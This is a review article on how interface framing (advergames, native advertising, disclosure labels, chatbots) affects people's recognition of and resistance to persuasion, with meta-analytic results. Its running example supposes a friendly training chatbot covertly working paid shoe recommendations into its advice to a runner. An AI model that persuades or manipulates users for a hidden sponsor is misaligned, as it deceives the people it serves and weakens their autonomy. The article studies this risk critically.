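# Interface framing and users' defenses against persuasion by AI agents

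## How people recognize persuasion and resist it

Resistance to persuasion is people's tendency to keep their beliefs and habits when someone tries to change them. It depends partly on noticing the attempt. Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied this mostly with advertisements and salespeople, but an AI agent can make the same argument as an advertisement without looking or sounding like one. Interface framing is everything that presents an agent to a user apart from the content of its arguments: format, labels, game elements, voice, face, body and stated role.

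A runner who needs new shoes might come across the same sales pitch three times in one day, that a certain shoe has a foam sole that spares the knees. In the morning she reads it on a news site, in a box marked "Advertisement". At lunch it appears in a phone game where the shoe makes her character faster (marketers call a game that advertises one brand an advergame). In the evening a friendly chatbot that has been helping her with a training plan, and has a record of her sore knee, mentions the shoe in passing. Only the news site labels the pitch as paid advertising. Whether this makes the game or the chatbot more persuasive is an empirical question.

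### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Most research on that question goes back to a model from consumer psychology. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, the persuader and the target each have their own goals, and the target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject of the message, here shoes and knees. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, for example that a brand exaggerates or that a shop assistant works on commission. Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about who tries to persuade them, why, with what tactics, and how to respond.

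The model's best-known idea is the "change of meaning": a compliment, a free sample or a shared hobby takes on a different meaning once the target sees it as a tactic. The runner may like it that the chatbot brings up her knee, but if she then learns that the shoe company pays for mentions, she sees the same remark as a sales technique. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes how people may carry a negative response from one case to the next, and may even form blanket beliefs, such as that all advertising is untruthful.

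Under the model, a user who wrongly suspects a chatbot of having a sales motive is still using persuasion knowledge. Users can also cope without refusing, since Friestad and Wright described consumers who use sales attempts to refine their opinions of the product and the seller. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reports that the model's influence has grown over three decades. Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind, however, and *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) points out that the model omits features peculiar to AI agents, such as their ability to adapt their own personality or retrieve large amounts of information. Users are probably weakest in agent knowledge, because most adults have had years to learn what a shop assistant wants but far less time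 to learn what the company behind a chatbot wants.

People who have persuasion knowledge do not always use it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that to use it, a person must think of a persuasion motive and have attention to spare. Their experiments compared mentally busy targets of a salesperson with observers who had no other task. When an ulterior motive was easy to think of, both groups used persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When the motive was harder to think of, the busy targets used this knowledge less and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. A person talking with an AI agent has to read, think and reply, so she is in the position of the busy target. Someone who reads the transcript later is closer to the observer and may spot tactics that she missed.

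### Three ways presentation could weaken defenses

If recognition depends on these conditions, interface framing could make an agent more persuasive without improving its arguments. This might happen in at least three ways, all of which are hypotheses that need testing in experiments on particular interfaces.

The way a message is presented may remove the cues that it is meant to persuade. People learn what advertisements look like, and some avoid even looking at them, as web users did with banner ads in eye-movement research cited by Fransen and colleagues. Advergames give fewer of these cues, as do native advertisements, which are paid messages that imitate the unpaid content around them. According to the same review, people argue less with a narrative because its persuasive purpose is less clear, but they may start arguing when something in it reveals that purpose. If presentation has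 this effect, recognition should drop when the cues disappear and recover when a disclosure restores them. A disclosure is a label or notice saying that someone paid for the content, that an AI made it or that it aims to persuade.

Presentation may also occupy attention. A player who has to react quickly has little time to ask who made the game and why. A label may help less in this case, because the player may be too busy to think about it. The same distraction can also make persuasion less effective, since a pitch that players barely notice is unlikely to change their minds. According to the dual-process theories of persuasion that Vonschallen and colleagues summarize, people who lack the motivation or capacity to weigh arguments rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is, and the attitudes they form this way tend to be less stable.

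Finally, a pleasant voice, a face or a shared history may create liking that carries over to the message. The runner can know that the chatbot is promoting a shoe and still give it the benefit of the doubt. A disclosure would then raise recognition but barely change persuasion. Liking could also backfire, because someone who discovers a sales motive in a companion may take more offense than she would at a shop assistant, from whom she expected it.

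One design can do several of these things at once. An experiment that compares a complete talking avatar with a plain text window can therefore show that the presentation mattered, but not which of these things made the difference.

### Recognition and resistance are separate outcomes

Recognition means noticing that a message or agent is trying to persuade. Resistance means moving less, or not at all, toward what the persuader wants. A person can do both, neither, or only one of these, as the runner's case illustrates, so evidence of one doesn't establish the other.

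| | Persuaded | Not persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed the attempt** | She sees the word "Advertisement", finds the claim about knees convincing and buys the shoe. | She sees that the chatbot keeps steering her toward one brand, thinks of two reasons to doubt the claim and keeps her old shoes. |
| **Did not notice the attempt** | She plays the game for a week, never thinks of it as advertising and comes to prefer the brand. | She takes the chatbot's tip for neutral advice but ignores it, because the shoe costs too much. |

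If a runner ignores a tip because of the price, Fransen and colleagues would call this outcome resistance, which means only that the person did not change. In motivated resistance, the person wants to oppose the influence. Knowles and Linn (2004), in *Resistance and Persuasion*, trace the two meanings partly to method, because some studies have access to people's experience and others only to the result. They also note that people who want to resist may not succeed. The outcome is the safer definition for comparing interfaces, and claims about motive need separate evidence.

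A disclosure could sharply increase how many people recognize an attempt to persuade them, yet leave them just as persuaded. Researchers who measured only recognition would count that disclosure as a success.

### Forewarning, counterarguing and reactance

Research on forewarning, or telling people that a persuasion attempt is coming, provides the most direct evidence that recognizing persuasion can lead people to resist it. Some warnings state the intent to persuade, and others give the message's topic and position. Hass and Grady tested both kinds in a 1975 experiment, described in a chapter of Knowles and Linn's volume. They told some participants that a taped message was "designed to change your mind" and others that it would argue for raising the New York subway fare to 50 cents.

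Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments on warnings in two meta-analyses. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were less persuaded than people who received the message without a warning, by a modest 0.38 standard deviations (d = −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.28). In seven studies that allowed a comparison with people who received no message, the warned group was still 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position, although the interval included zero when the calculation allowed the true effect to differ between studies. A warning seems to reduce a message's effect rather than eliminate it.

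Counterarguing is the most likely mechanism. A person notices where the message conflicts with what she already believes and thinks of objections. This takes motivation and effort, which is consistent with Wood and Quinn's results. When the topic had immediate consequences for participants, such as a new university exam that would start at once, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations. On less involving topics, the effect was close to zero (d = −0.01). In three studies that gave people a distracting task between the warning and the message, the resistance disappeared (d = 0.20, with an interval that included zero).

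The distraction result supports the idea that occupied attention weakens defenses. The experimenters had told these participants what was coming, so the distracted participants probably still recognized the persuasion but did not resist it. Three studies are limited evidence, though, and the distraction came before the message, whereas a game distracts the player during it.

A person with little attention to spare can still use a less demanding defense called source derogation, which means dismissing a message because of who sent it. Fransen and colleagues note that it requires processing only a single cue. An interface can display that cue prominently or leave it out.

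A warning can shift people toward the persuader's position before they receive the message. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at that point, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations. It was large when people expected an expert (0.71), absent when they expected a peer, and nearly disappeared if the experimenters canceled the message. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to give in agree early to avoid feeling gullible. The apparent effect of a warning therefore depends on when researchers measure it.

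Reactance is the motive to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat. *When Visual Communication Backfires* treats attempted persuasion as the threat of most interest to communication research. Fransen and colleagues describe reactance as a blend of anger and counterarguing that can arise even when the message serves the person's interests. In strong cases, people do the opposite of what the message recommends. According to Knowles and Linn, blatant and demanding requests provoke more reactance than subtle ones.

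Machines can provoke it too. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats with about 500 participants, people reported more negative thoughts (2.83 versus 2.44 on average) and more anger (1.77 versus 1.49) when a setting change came without a transparent justification. The message's wording also affected how threatened they felt.

Reactance probably does not explain the effect of forewarning, however. If it did, announcing an intent to persuade should provoke more resistance than announcing only the topic and position, but Wood and Quinn found almost the same effect for both (−0.45 and −0.42). Counterarguing requires free attention and a claim to argue with, while reactance requires little more than a sense of pressure. A pushy AI avatar might therefore put people on guard even when they have no time to weigh what it tells them.

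### Measuring persuasion knowledge without creating it

Researchers use "persuasion knowledge" to mean at least two things, which they measure differently. One is a lasting trait, for which Bearden, Hardesty and Rose built a short scale in 2001. People rate, for example, how well they see through sales gimmicks. The other is how a person understands a message in a particular encounter. Researchers ask whether she took it for advertising, who she thinks paid for it and what she thinks it was for. Only questions about the encounter measure recognition, and a high score on the trait scale does not show that a person used her knowledge on a given occasion.

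Questions about the encounter can create the suspicion they are meant to detect. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a standard set of items that includes "The message tried to manipulate me." Reading that item introduces the idea to viewers who had not thought of it. Indirect evidence that this matters comes from the experiments in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*. Participants who focused on avoiding losses were more vigilant than those who focused on gains, but once the experimenters had primed suspicion, the two groups reacted to advertisements in much the same way.

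Open questions are less leading, but they can also interfere. In Wood and Quinn's data, people who wrote down their thoughts between the warning and the message resisted more (d = −0.64) than people who did not (d = −0.38), though the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers usually measure attitudes first and ask about persuasion afterwards, so that the question cannot affect the attitudes reported. But this order does little to improve the measure of recognition, because participants who answer "yes" may have noticed the attempt only when asked. A control group that receives a neutral message helps, because the share of its members who report a persuasion attempt shows how much suspicion the question alone produces. A "no" is also ambiguous. Fransen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can use persuasion knowledge automatically and without awareness, so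 someone may resist a tactic without being able to name it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Whether a persuasion attempt is wrong is a separate question. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The two often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body.

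Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Some define it as covert, while others offer counterexamples. El-Sayed and colleagues leave covertness out of their definition of manipulative AI output, with good reason, because some manipulation works against reason openly, by stirring an emotion or desire the person is fully aware of. For example, a shopper can notice that a countdown clock is making her anxious and still buy.

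Influence that goes unnoticed can be harmless. When the chatbot correctly mentions that worn soles are bad for a sore knee, the runner may replace hers without ever thinking of the remark as persuasion. She seems to have lost nothing if the advice is sound and serves her own aims. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which is the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy, from harm in the outcome, which honest persuasion can also cause. For example, good reasons may convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about. Low recognition therefore does not prove manipulation. It also differs from what manipulation evaluations usually measure, which is how often an AI model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far people change after talking to it (efficacy).

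Persuasion can still succeed after people notice the attempt. Most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively and judge marketers less favorably, but the meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that results vary considerably. Across the four studies of *Beyond Skepticism*, drawing on persuasion knowledge could even make a seller more credible, presumably because knowing how selling works helps a buyer recognize a fair offer as well as a trick. The runner who reads "Advertisement" above the claim about knees may look up the cited trial, find it sound and order the shoes.

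## Advertising games

The phone game that the runner plays at lunch is an advertising game, a genre that dates back to the arcades of the early 1980s. In Tapper, an early example, the player was a bartender serving Budweiser. The brand pulled the game from American arcades after critics accused it of advertising alcohol to minors, according to van Berlo, van Reijmersdal and Eisend (2021), in *The Gamification of Branded Content*.

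*Brands in a game or a game for brands?* (Ghosh, Sreejesh and Dwivedi, 2022) describes a Kellogg's advergame for the breakfast cereal Froot Loops. The player throws food into a monster's mouth and earns points for fruit, but more points for the cereal. The monster greets fruit with a moderate "mmm" and cereal with a loud "Mmmmm". Kellogg's wanted to present the cereal as superior to fresh fruit, and the player acts out that claim repeatedly and is rewarded each time. The game never puts the claim into words, so a child who might have objected to it in a commercial has no statement to object to.

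In in-game advertising, unlike in an advergame, a company buys space in a game that people play for its own sake. For example, posters for the film *Iron Man* appeared in The Sims 3. Van Berlo and colleagues cite a content analysis in which about half of the advergames required players to collect packages or logos to finish, and another 20 percent gave a bonus for collecting them.

All three routes from the previous section could operate in such a game because it has few of the usual signs of advertising, keeps the player busy, and is fun. Experiments can show whether players recognize the advertising less often and whether it persuades them more. It is harder to show that it persuades them more because they recognize it less often.

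### Five effects from 38 data sets

Van Berlo and colleagues searched five databases in June 2020 and found 1,713 different papers. They selected 256 to read in full and kept only experiments that compared an advergame with something else. They excluded games that showed several companies' brands, because these are games with in-game advertising rather than advergames. They also dropped three papers because they could not obtain the necessary statistics. This left 29 papers with 38 data sets.

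For three of the outcomes, the comparison was always another form of advertising, such as a television commercial or a web banner. For persuasion and choice, some studies compared players with people who saw another advertisement, some with people who saw no advertising, and some with the same players before the game. "Persuasion" here means liking the brand or intending to buy it, and "choice" means picking it, for example from a selection of snacks. A positive correlation in the table means advergame players scored higher than the comparison group.

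| Outcome | Data sets | Participants | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the ad | 6 | 1,568 | .20 | .03 to .37 |
| Memory for the brand or product | 8 | 1,669 | −.16 | −.29 to −.03 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 5,048 | .11 | .05 to .16 |
| Choice | 9 | 2,177 | .16 | .08 to .25 |
| Persuasion knowledge | 7 | 1,721 | −.18 | −.30 to −.07 |

To compare these results with experiments that report differences in standard deviations, one can convert a correlation r into a standardized mean difference d. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

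- Persuasion knowledge: 2 × (−0.18) / √(1 − 0.0324) = −0.36 / 0.984 = −0.37
- Persuasion: 2 × 0.11 / √(1 − 0.0121) = 0.22 / 0.994 = 0.22
- Choice: 2 × 0.16 / √(1 − 0.0256) = 0.32 / 0.987 = 0.32

By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of 0.37 means that about 64 percent of people who saw another kind of advertisement show more persuasion knowledge than the average advergame player, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. For persuasion, about 59 percent of players would respond more favorably to the brand than the average person in the comparison group. If half of the comparison group picked the brand, about 63 percent of players would. A newer meta-analysis, Yoon, Lee and Chen (2025), in *The Gamification of Advertising*, covers both advergames and in-game advertising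 and also finds small to moderate effects on psychological and behavioral responses.

The estimate for persuasion knowledge has the weakest support relative to its importance. Only seven data sets measured it, five of them with children or young teenagers. Its interval runs from −0.63 to −0.14 standard deviations, so the loss of recognition could be substantial or slight. Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. Van Berlo and colleagues put the variance of the true correlation at .02, a standard deviation of about .14, which suggests that some advergames lower recognition considerably and others hardly at all. Some studies measured whether people could tell commercial from noncommercial content, while others measured how critically people processed the message, which is closer to resistance than to recognition.

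Players recognized the advertising less and were more persuaded by it, but the meta-analysis estimated these effects separately and did not test whether the players who missed the advertising were the ones it persuaded. The persuasion estimate also includes 25 data sets with no measure of persuasion knowledge. A designer who hides the sales pitch well may also make a more enjoyable game, so enjoyment, rather than poor recognition, could explain the persuasion.

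### Why age matters

Advergames persuade older participants less. In the 33 data sets that reported age, the average age ranged from 6.5 to 45.9 years, with a median of about 12. For each additional year of average age, the correlation between playing and persuasion fell by about .01. At that rate, a ten-year increase would lower the correlation by about .10, nearly as much as the overall effect of .11. This figure is rough because the coefficient is rounded. The decline remained when van Berlo and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparisons with other advertising.

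They attribute the decline to people learning over the years how advertising works. But the analysis concerned persuasion and did not test whether older players recognized advergames more often. It also compared studies with different average ages, and those studies may have differed in other ways, including the games they used.

Adults may also find advergames less engaging than children do. In three experiments, Ghosh and colleagues found that children responded more favorably to a brand in an advergame than to one in an in-game advertisement, while adults showed the opposite pattern. Engagement with the game helped explain the effect on intentions to buy. Advergames tend to be short and easy, which may suit children better than adults. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about applying the average effects to a playful AI agent with adult users.

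Even among children, studies do not always find age differences. Neyens, Smits and Boyland (2017) randomly assigned 940 Flemish children aged 6 to 14 to an advergame, a television commercial or no advertising. Children who played the game had more positive attitudes to the brand than children in the other two groups. They were also more inclined to pester their parents for the product than children who saw the commercial, mainly because they liked the game more than the commercial. This indirect effect was no weaker in older children.

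However, children who had seen no advertising were just as inclined to pester as those who had played the game. In this control group, 67 percent preferred Kellogg's Coco-Pops to three similar brands, compared with 75 percent of those who had played the game and 66 percent of those who had watched the commercial. An advergame can therefore outperform a commercial without clearly increasing demand for a product that most children already want.

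### Liking the game and knowing its purpose

*Comparing TV ads and advergames targeting children* (Panić, Cauberghe and De Pelsmacker, 2013), which the meta-analysis had to leave out, looks more closely at how an advergame persuades. It tested a game and a commercial for Lay's potato chips. The study is also a chapter of Panić's doctoral thesis, *New, digital media and the effectiveness of persuasive communication strategies* (2014), which describes the materials and results in detail.

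The participants were 254 Belgian schoolchildren with an average age of eight. One group watched part of an episode of *SpongeBob SquarePants* that included a 30-second Lay's commercial, with notices before and after it to mark the advertising break. A second group played a game in which they had to reach a party in time and earned bonus points for collecting bags of chips on the way. A third group played the same game after seeing a full-screen notice that read "Play the Lays advergame!"

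Afterwards, the children used a scale of five smiley faces to rate how much they liked the game or commercial and whether they would ask their parents to buy the chips. Two questions measured persuasion knowledge. The first was who had made the game or commercial, and the wrong answers included a teacher and a pirate. The second was what the game or commercial was meant to get the child to do, and the correct answer was to buy Lay's chips.

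The researchers then ran a separate regression for each group to see whether persuasion knowledge and liking predicted requests for the chips. A positive coefficient in the table means that children who scored higher on that predictor also tended to score higher on requests, with the other predictor held constant. An asterisk marks coefficients statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | TV commercial | Advergame | Advergame with notice |
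|---|---|---|---|
| Average liking (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 4.59 | 4.67 |
| Average intention to ask for the chips (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.56 | 2.92 |
| Coefficient for persuasion knowledge | −.24* | .15 | .13 |
| Coefficient for liking | .03 | .24* | .27 |

Children who played either version of the game showed less persuasion knowledge than those who saw the commercial. Among the commercial's viewers, those with more of this knowledge were less inclined to ask for the chips, as one would expect if they used it as a defense. In the game without a notice, requests were predicted by how much children liked the game rather than by their persuasion knowledge. Panić and colleagues concluded that commercials and advergames persuade through different mechanisms.

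The data support the conclusion about persuasion knowledge better than the one about liking. Dividing a coefficient by its t-value gives its standard error, which allows a rough comparison between the commercial and the game without a notice. The coefficients for persuasion knowledge differ by .39, or about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The coefficients for liking differ by only .21, or about 1.3 standard errors, so the study does not establish that liking matters more in a game than in a commercial. The researchers also measured liking and persuasion knowledge but did not vary them experimentally, and a child may like a game about the chips because they already love the chips.

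The question about the game's purpose may also have made the game seem harder to recognize than it was. One answer scored as wrong was "game", which is sensible from a child who has just played one but would be odd for a commercial. Play also lasted about two minutes, four times as long as the commercial.

According to Panić, the notice did not raise persuasion knowledge, but it produced a statistically significant drop in the intention to ask for the chips, from 3.56 to 2.92. The notice was not simply too hard to understand, since a separate group of 44 children who saw only the notices understood the one for the game at least as well as the one for the commercial break. An and Stern (2011), in *Mitigating the effects of advergames on children*, had tested advertising-break notices in an advergame with 112 children aged 8 to 11. Those notices did not help the children detect the game's commercial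 nature either, but Panić reports that they reduced the desire to buy the product.

A notice can therefore weaken persuasion without a measurable rise in recognition. An and Stern suggested that children who see a notice shift their attention from the brand to the game. The coefficient for liking was slightly larger in the game with a notice than in the game without one (.27 versus .24), and it lost significance only because the estimate was less precise. The loss of significance therefore doesn't support Panić and colleagues' view that the notice also weakened the effect of liking. It remains unclear why the children asked for fewer chips.

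### Evidence for the three routes

Advergames seem to hide the signs people use to recognize advertising. *Changing the Game*, an experiment with 82 undergraduates, found that an advergame was harder to recognize as advertising than an online video commercial. A prominently displayed brand offset this difficulty, while an inconspicuous one added to it. However, the prominent brand was KFC and the inconspicuous one was Asus, so brand fame or product type may have contributed.

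It is less clear that advergames persuade by hiding the signs of advertising. In an exploratory analysis, van Berlo and colleagues found that games in which players could pick up, throw or collect the brand's logo were more persuasive. This seems to count against that explanation, since handling the logo should draw attention to the brand. But the result does not rule the explanation out, because players may notice the brand without realizing that the game is an advertisement.

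The evidence that playing a game leaves little attention for anything else is mixed. Poorer memory for the brand fits this explanation, and Verhellen, Oates and colleagues (2014), in *Children's Responses to Traditional Versus Hybrid Advertising Formats*, also found that children had more trouble recalling the brand after an advergame than after a television commercial. But a brand that is small or in a corner of the screen would also be easy to forget. *Changing the Game* tested attention more directly by asking players how much mental effort they had spent, and effort did not significantly explain the lower recognition. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had few participants and relied on self-reports. Van Berlo and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate the effects of missing cues from those of limited attention.

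Attention could also matter at a later stage, by stopping players from using what they know. That would explain why persuasion knowledge predicted fewer requests after the Lay's commercial but not after the game. In *Effects of prominence, involvement, and persuasion knowledge*, Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2012) studied 105 children aged 7 to 12 and concluded that even those who understood an advergame's commercial purpose did not use this knowledge as a defense. If they are right, teaching children to recognize advergames would not be enough to protect them.

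Liking the game is the best-supported explanation of why advertising games persuade, at least in children. Van Berlo and colleagues distinguish several ways this can work. Players may attribute their pleasure in the game to the brand, or mistake leftover excitement from the game for excitement about the product. Repeatedly pairing the brand with pleasant events can also build an association without the player's active attention. All of these processes can occur even when the player recognizes the advertising.

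The large Flemish experiment makes this explanation more credible, because there too liking accounted for the game's advantage over the commercial and persuasion knowledge did not. But in a second experiment, with 128 children, Panić and her colleagues compared the Lay's game with one in which players collected healthy snacks, and liking the healthy game did not predict whether children would ask their parents for healthier snacks (a coefficient of .05). This is weak evidence against the liking route, because the children rated the healthy game 4.84 out of 5 on average, which left little variation in liking to predict anything.

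Some studies do find that persuasion knowledge affects how children respond to advergames, though not always as a defense. When Verhellen and colleagues showed children a trailer followed by an advergame, those who did not understand its persuasive intent came to like the brand more than those who did. In *Children and advergames* (2017), a study of 279 children aged 10 to 12, children with more persuasion knowledge had, by contrast, stronger intentions to buy. The coefficient for the Lay's game was also positive, at .15, but not significant. One possible reason is that children have to notice the brand before they can name the company behind a game. A question about who made the game may therefore partly measure attention to the brand, and attention can make a product more appealing.

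In *How sponsorship transparency mitigates negative effects of advertising recognition* (Evans, Wojdynski and Hoy, 2019), adults with an average age of about 33 liked advergames less than online video commercials. The study used eight of each, so it is less likely that one unusually good or bad game decided the result. Participants responded less favorably when they recognized the advertising, but this effect was weaker when they felt that the message was open about who had sponsored it.

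## Advertisements that look like news articles

A sponsored news article demands no more attention than the articles around it, unlike an advergame, which keeps people busy. If readers are less guarded with a sponsored article than with a banner ad, it is more likely because the article lacks the usual signs of advertising or because they trust the publisher than because they are distracted.

The runner read about the foam sole in a box marked "Advertisement". The shoe company could instead pay the news site to publish an article on why runners' knees hurt, with a headline, a photograph and an interview, and put the same claim halfway down. *Saving media or trading on trust?* (Amazeen and Muddiman, 2017) describes how such native advertisements copy the format, font and tone of the publisher's journalism and play down their source. Readers then can't use layout and style to tell the advertisement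 from news, and often the only cue left is a short label such as "sponsored content".

The publisher may make the advertisement itself. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the sponsored-content team at the news site Politico produced an interactive graphic titled "10 inconvenient truths about the Clinton Foundation". Labels at the top identified it as a paid advertisement for Donald Trump. According to Boston University's *In the Fake News Era, Native Ads Are Muddying the Waters*, readers in important swing states spent an average of four minutes on it, though this does not show that it changed anyone's vote. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that by 2018, native advertising was the publishing industry's central source of digital revenue.

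Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky (2015), in *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, suggest that the format could mislead readers in two ways. Readers may not apply their usual skepticism toward advertising, and they may trust the advertiser's claims as if journalists had reported them. A label can correct either mistake only if readers see it and know what it means.

### Where the label stands and what it says

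The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments in which Wojdynski and Evans tested advertising labels. In the first, 242 people read two online stories, an editorial one and a native advertisement that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The advertisement had 12 versions, which combined four label wordings ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" and "presented by") with three label positions (the top, middle or bottom of the page). Only 17 readers, or 7 percent, identified it as advertising.

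Readers were seven times more likely to do so when the label contained "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used one of the vaguer terms. If the groups were about equal in size, that means roughly 15 people against 2, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

The second experiment tracked readers' eyes, and 17 percent of readers identified the advertising. Ninety percent looked at the label when it was in the middle of the page, 60 percent when it was at the bottom, and 40 percent when it was at the top. Readers were also more likely to recognize the advertisement when the label was in the middle, and Wojdynski and Evans found that visual attention accounted for the effect of position. Readers may skip the top of a page because they have learned to ignore banner ads.

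But many readers must have looked at the label without realizing that the article was an advertisement. With groups of equal size, about 63 percent of all readers looked at the label, more than three times the share who recognized the advertisement.

### A bank's article about smartphones

In a larger experiment, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018, *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*) showed a real advertisement to a representative sample of 800 US adults in early 2017. It was a 515-word article titled "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", which a marketing agency had produced for Bank of America. The page looked like one from Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. The article was shown to 738 participants with one of 24 versions of the page and its label. The other 62 saw it presented as an ordinary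 article, with a reporter's byline and a display ad.

After participants completed an unrelated task, the researchers asked them whether there had been any advertising on the page. Those who said yes described where it was and why they thought it was advertising. The researchers counted participants as having recognized the advertisement if they mentioned that the article, or the whole page, was or seemed like advertising. Only 9 percent recognized it by this measure. The table shows how this share varied with each feature of the label.

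| Feature of the label | Version | Recognized the article as advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small, light gray text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red box | 11.0% |
| Bank's logo beside the label | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

Wording and prominence had statistically significant effects, while the effect of the logo was just short of significance. Explicit wording more than tripled the share of readers who recognized the article as an advertisement, but seven in eight readers who saw the most explicit wording did not recognize it as one.

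Younger and more educated people were more likely to recognize the advertisement. The odds fell by about 3 percent with each year of age and rose by about 32 percent with each year of education. In a companion article on the same 738 readers, Amazeen and Wojdynski add that recognition was most common among those who followed the news for information. In studies of advergames, by contrast, older participants were persuaded less, but those studies mostly compared children of different ages. Among adults, familiarity with online formats may matter more than years of exposure to advertising in general.

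Readers who recognized the advertisement argued against it more in their minds, as the Persuasion Knowledge Model predicts. They also thought less of the publisher, rating it 4.09 for likability and 3.93 for credibility on seven-point scales, compared with 4.49 and 4.46 among readers who did not recognize the advertisement. The differences are about 0.32 and 0.44 standard deviations.

However, recognition of the advertisement was not randomly assigned, and only about 66 readers recognized it. They felt warmer toward journalism in general (60 on a 100-point scale, compared with 51 for the other readers), which suggests they may have differed from the rest beforehand. Amazeen and Wojdynski think that people who spot imitation journalism come to appreciate real journalism more. It is at least as likely that people who already value journalism read more carefully and take greater offense at a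 publisher that sells the news format to advertisers.

### Three ways a label can fail

Readers may not notice the label that identifies an article as an advertisement. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies and found that few people were aware of disclosures, but those who were did use their persuasion knowledge. Publishers have some reason to keep labels hard to notice, and critics have accused Twitter and *The New York Times* of making theirs less conspicuous, according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*. Labels also often disappear when native advertisements are posted on social media, according to work by Amazeen described in Gold (2025).

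Readers may also see the label but misunderstand it. "Partner content" does not make clear that the partner paid. Even an explicit label can mislead if readers do not connect it with the article. *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* (Wojdynski, 2016) describes an experiment with 343 people. Including a sponsor's logo made readers more likely to recognize the article as advertising, but it also led more of them to mistake the label for a separate display ad.

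Something similar may have happened with the bank's article. Across the whole sample, 48 percent said the page had contained advertising. Even if that figure includes everyone in the small display-ad groups, at least a third of those who saw the sponsored article said there was advertising but did not identify the article as the ad. Some of them may have meant the label or the logo.

Finally, a reader may understand the label and still respond to the message as she would have without it. A bigger font or a plainer word can help when people overlook or misread a label, but neither would change her response. This isn't clearly a failure, because the label still informed her. All three outcomes are also possible with a "Sponsored" label beside a chatbot's recommendation.

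### What labels change on average

Researchers have to compare people who see a label with people who do not to find out how often labels make a difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled such comparisons from 57 data sets on many kinds of sponsored content, including articles, television product placement, blogs and advergames. It left out Wojdynski and Evans's work because every version of their advertisement had a label.

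The table gives the main pooled correlations and their equivalents in standard deviations, calculated with the formula used for advergames. A positive number means people who saw a disclosure scored higher. Eisend and colleagues corrected the correlations for measurement error, so the differences in actual questionnaire scores would be somewhat smaller.

| Outcome | Data sets | Correlation | Difference in standard deviations |
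|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 19 | .255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 17 | .257 | 0.53 |
| Skepticism and other critical reactions | 10 | .110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | 26 | −.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | 33 | −.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | 19 | −.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

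Eisend and colleagues call the critical reactions "resistance", but the last two rows are closer to resistance as an outcome. Disclosures raised recognition more than twice as much as they lowered attitudes to the brand, and had no clear effect on what people intended to do. The third kind of failure therefore seems common, at least if one judges a label by whether it changes intentions.

The effects varied widely between studies. Labels increased recognition about twice as much when they included the word "advertising" (a correlation of .418, compared with .204 without it). The effect was also larger in samples limited to people who had noticed the disclosure (.396, compared with .209). Both results fit the experiments on news articles. In children and adolescents, disclosures barely affected recognition (.019, compared with .300 in adults), much like the notice before the Lay's advergame.

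Disclosures shown after the content lowered attitudes to the brand considerably (−.348), while disclosures at other times had little effect (−.048). Readers who find out only at the end that the content was paid for, and by whom, may correct their opinion. But they answer the researchers' questions soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether the correction lasts.

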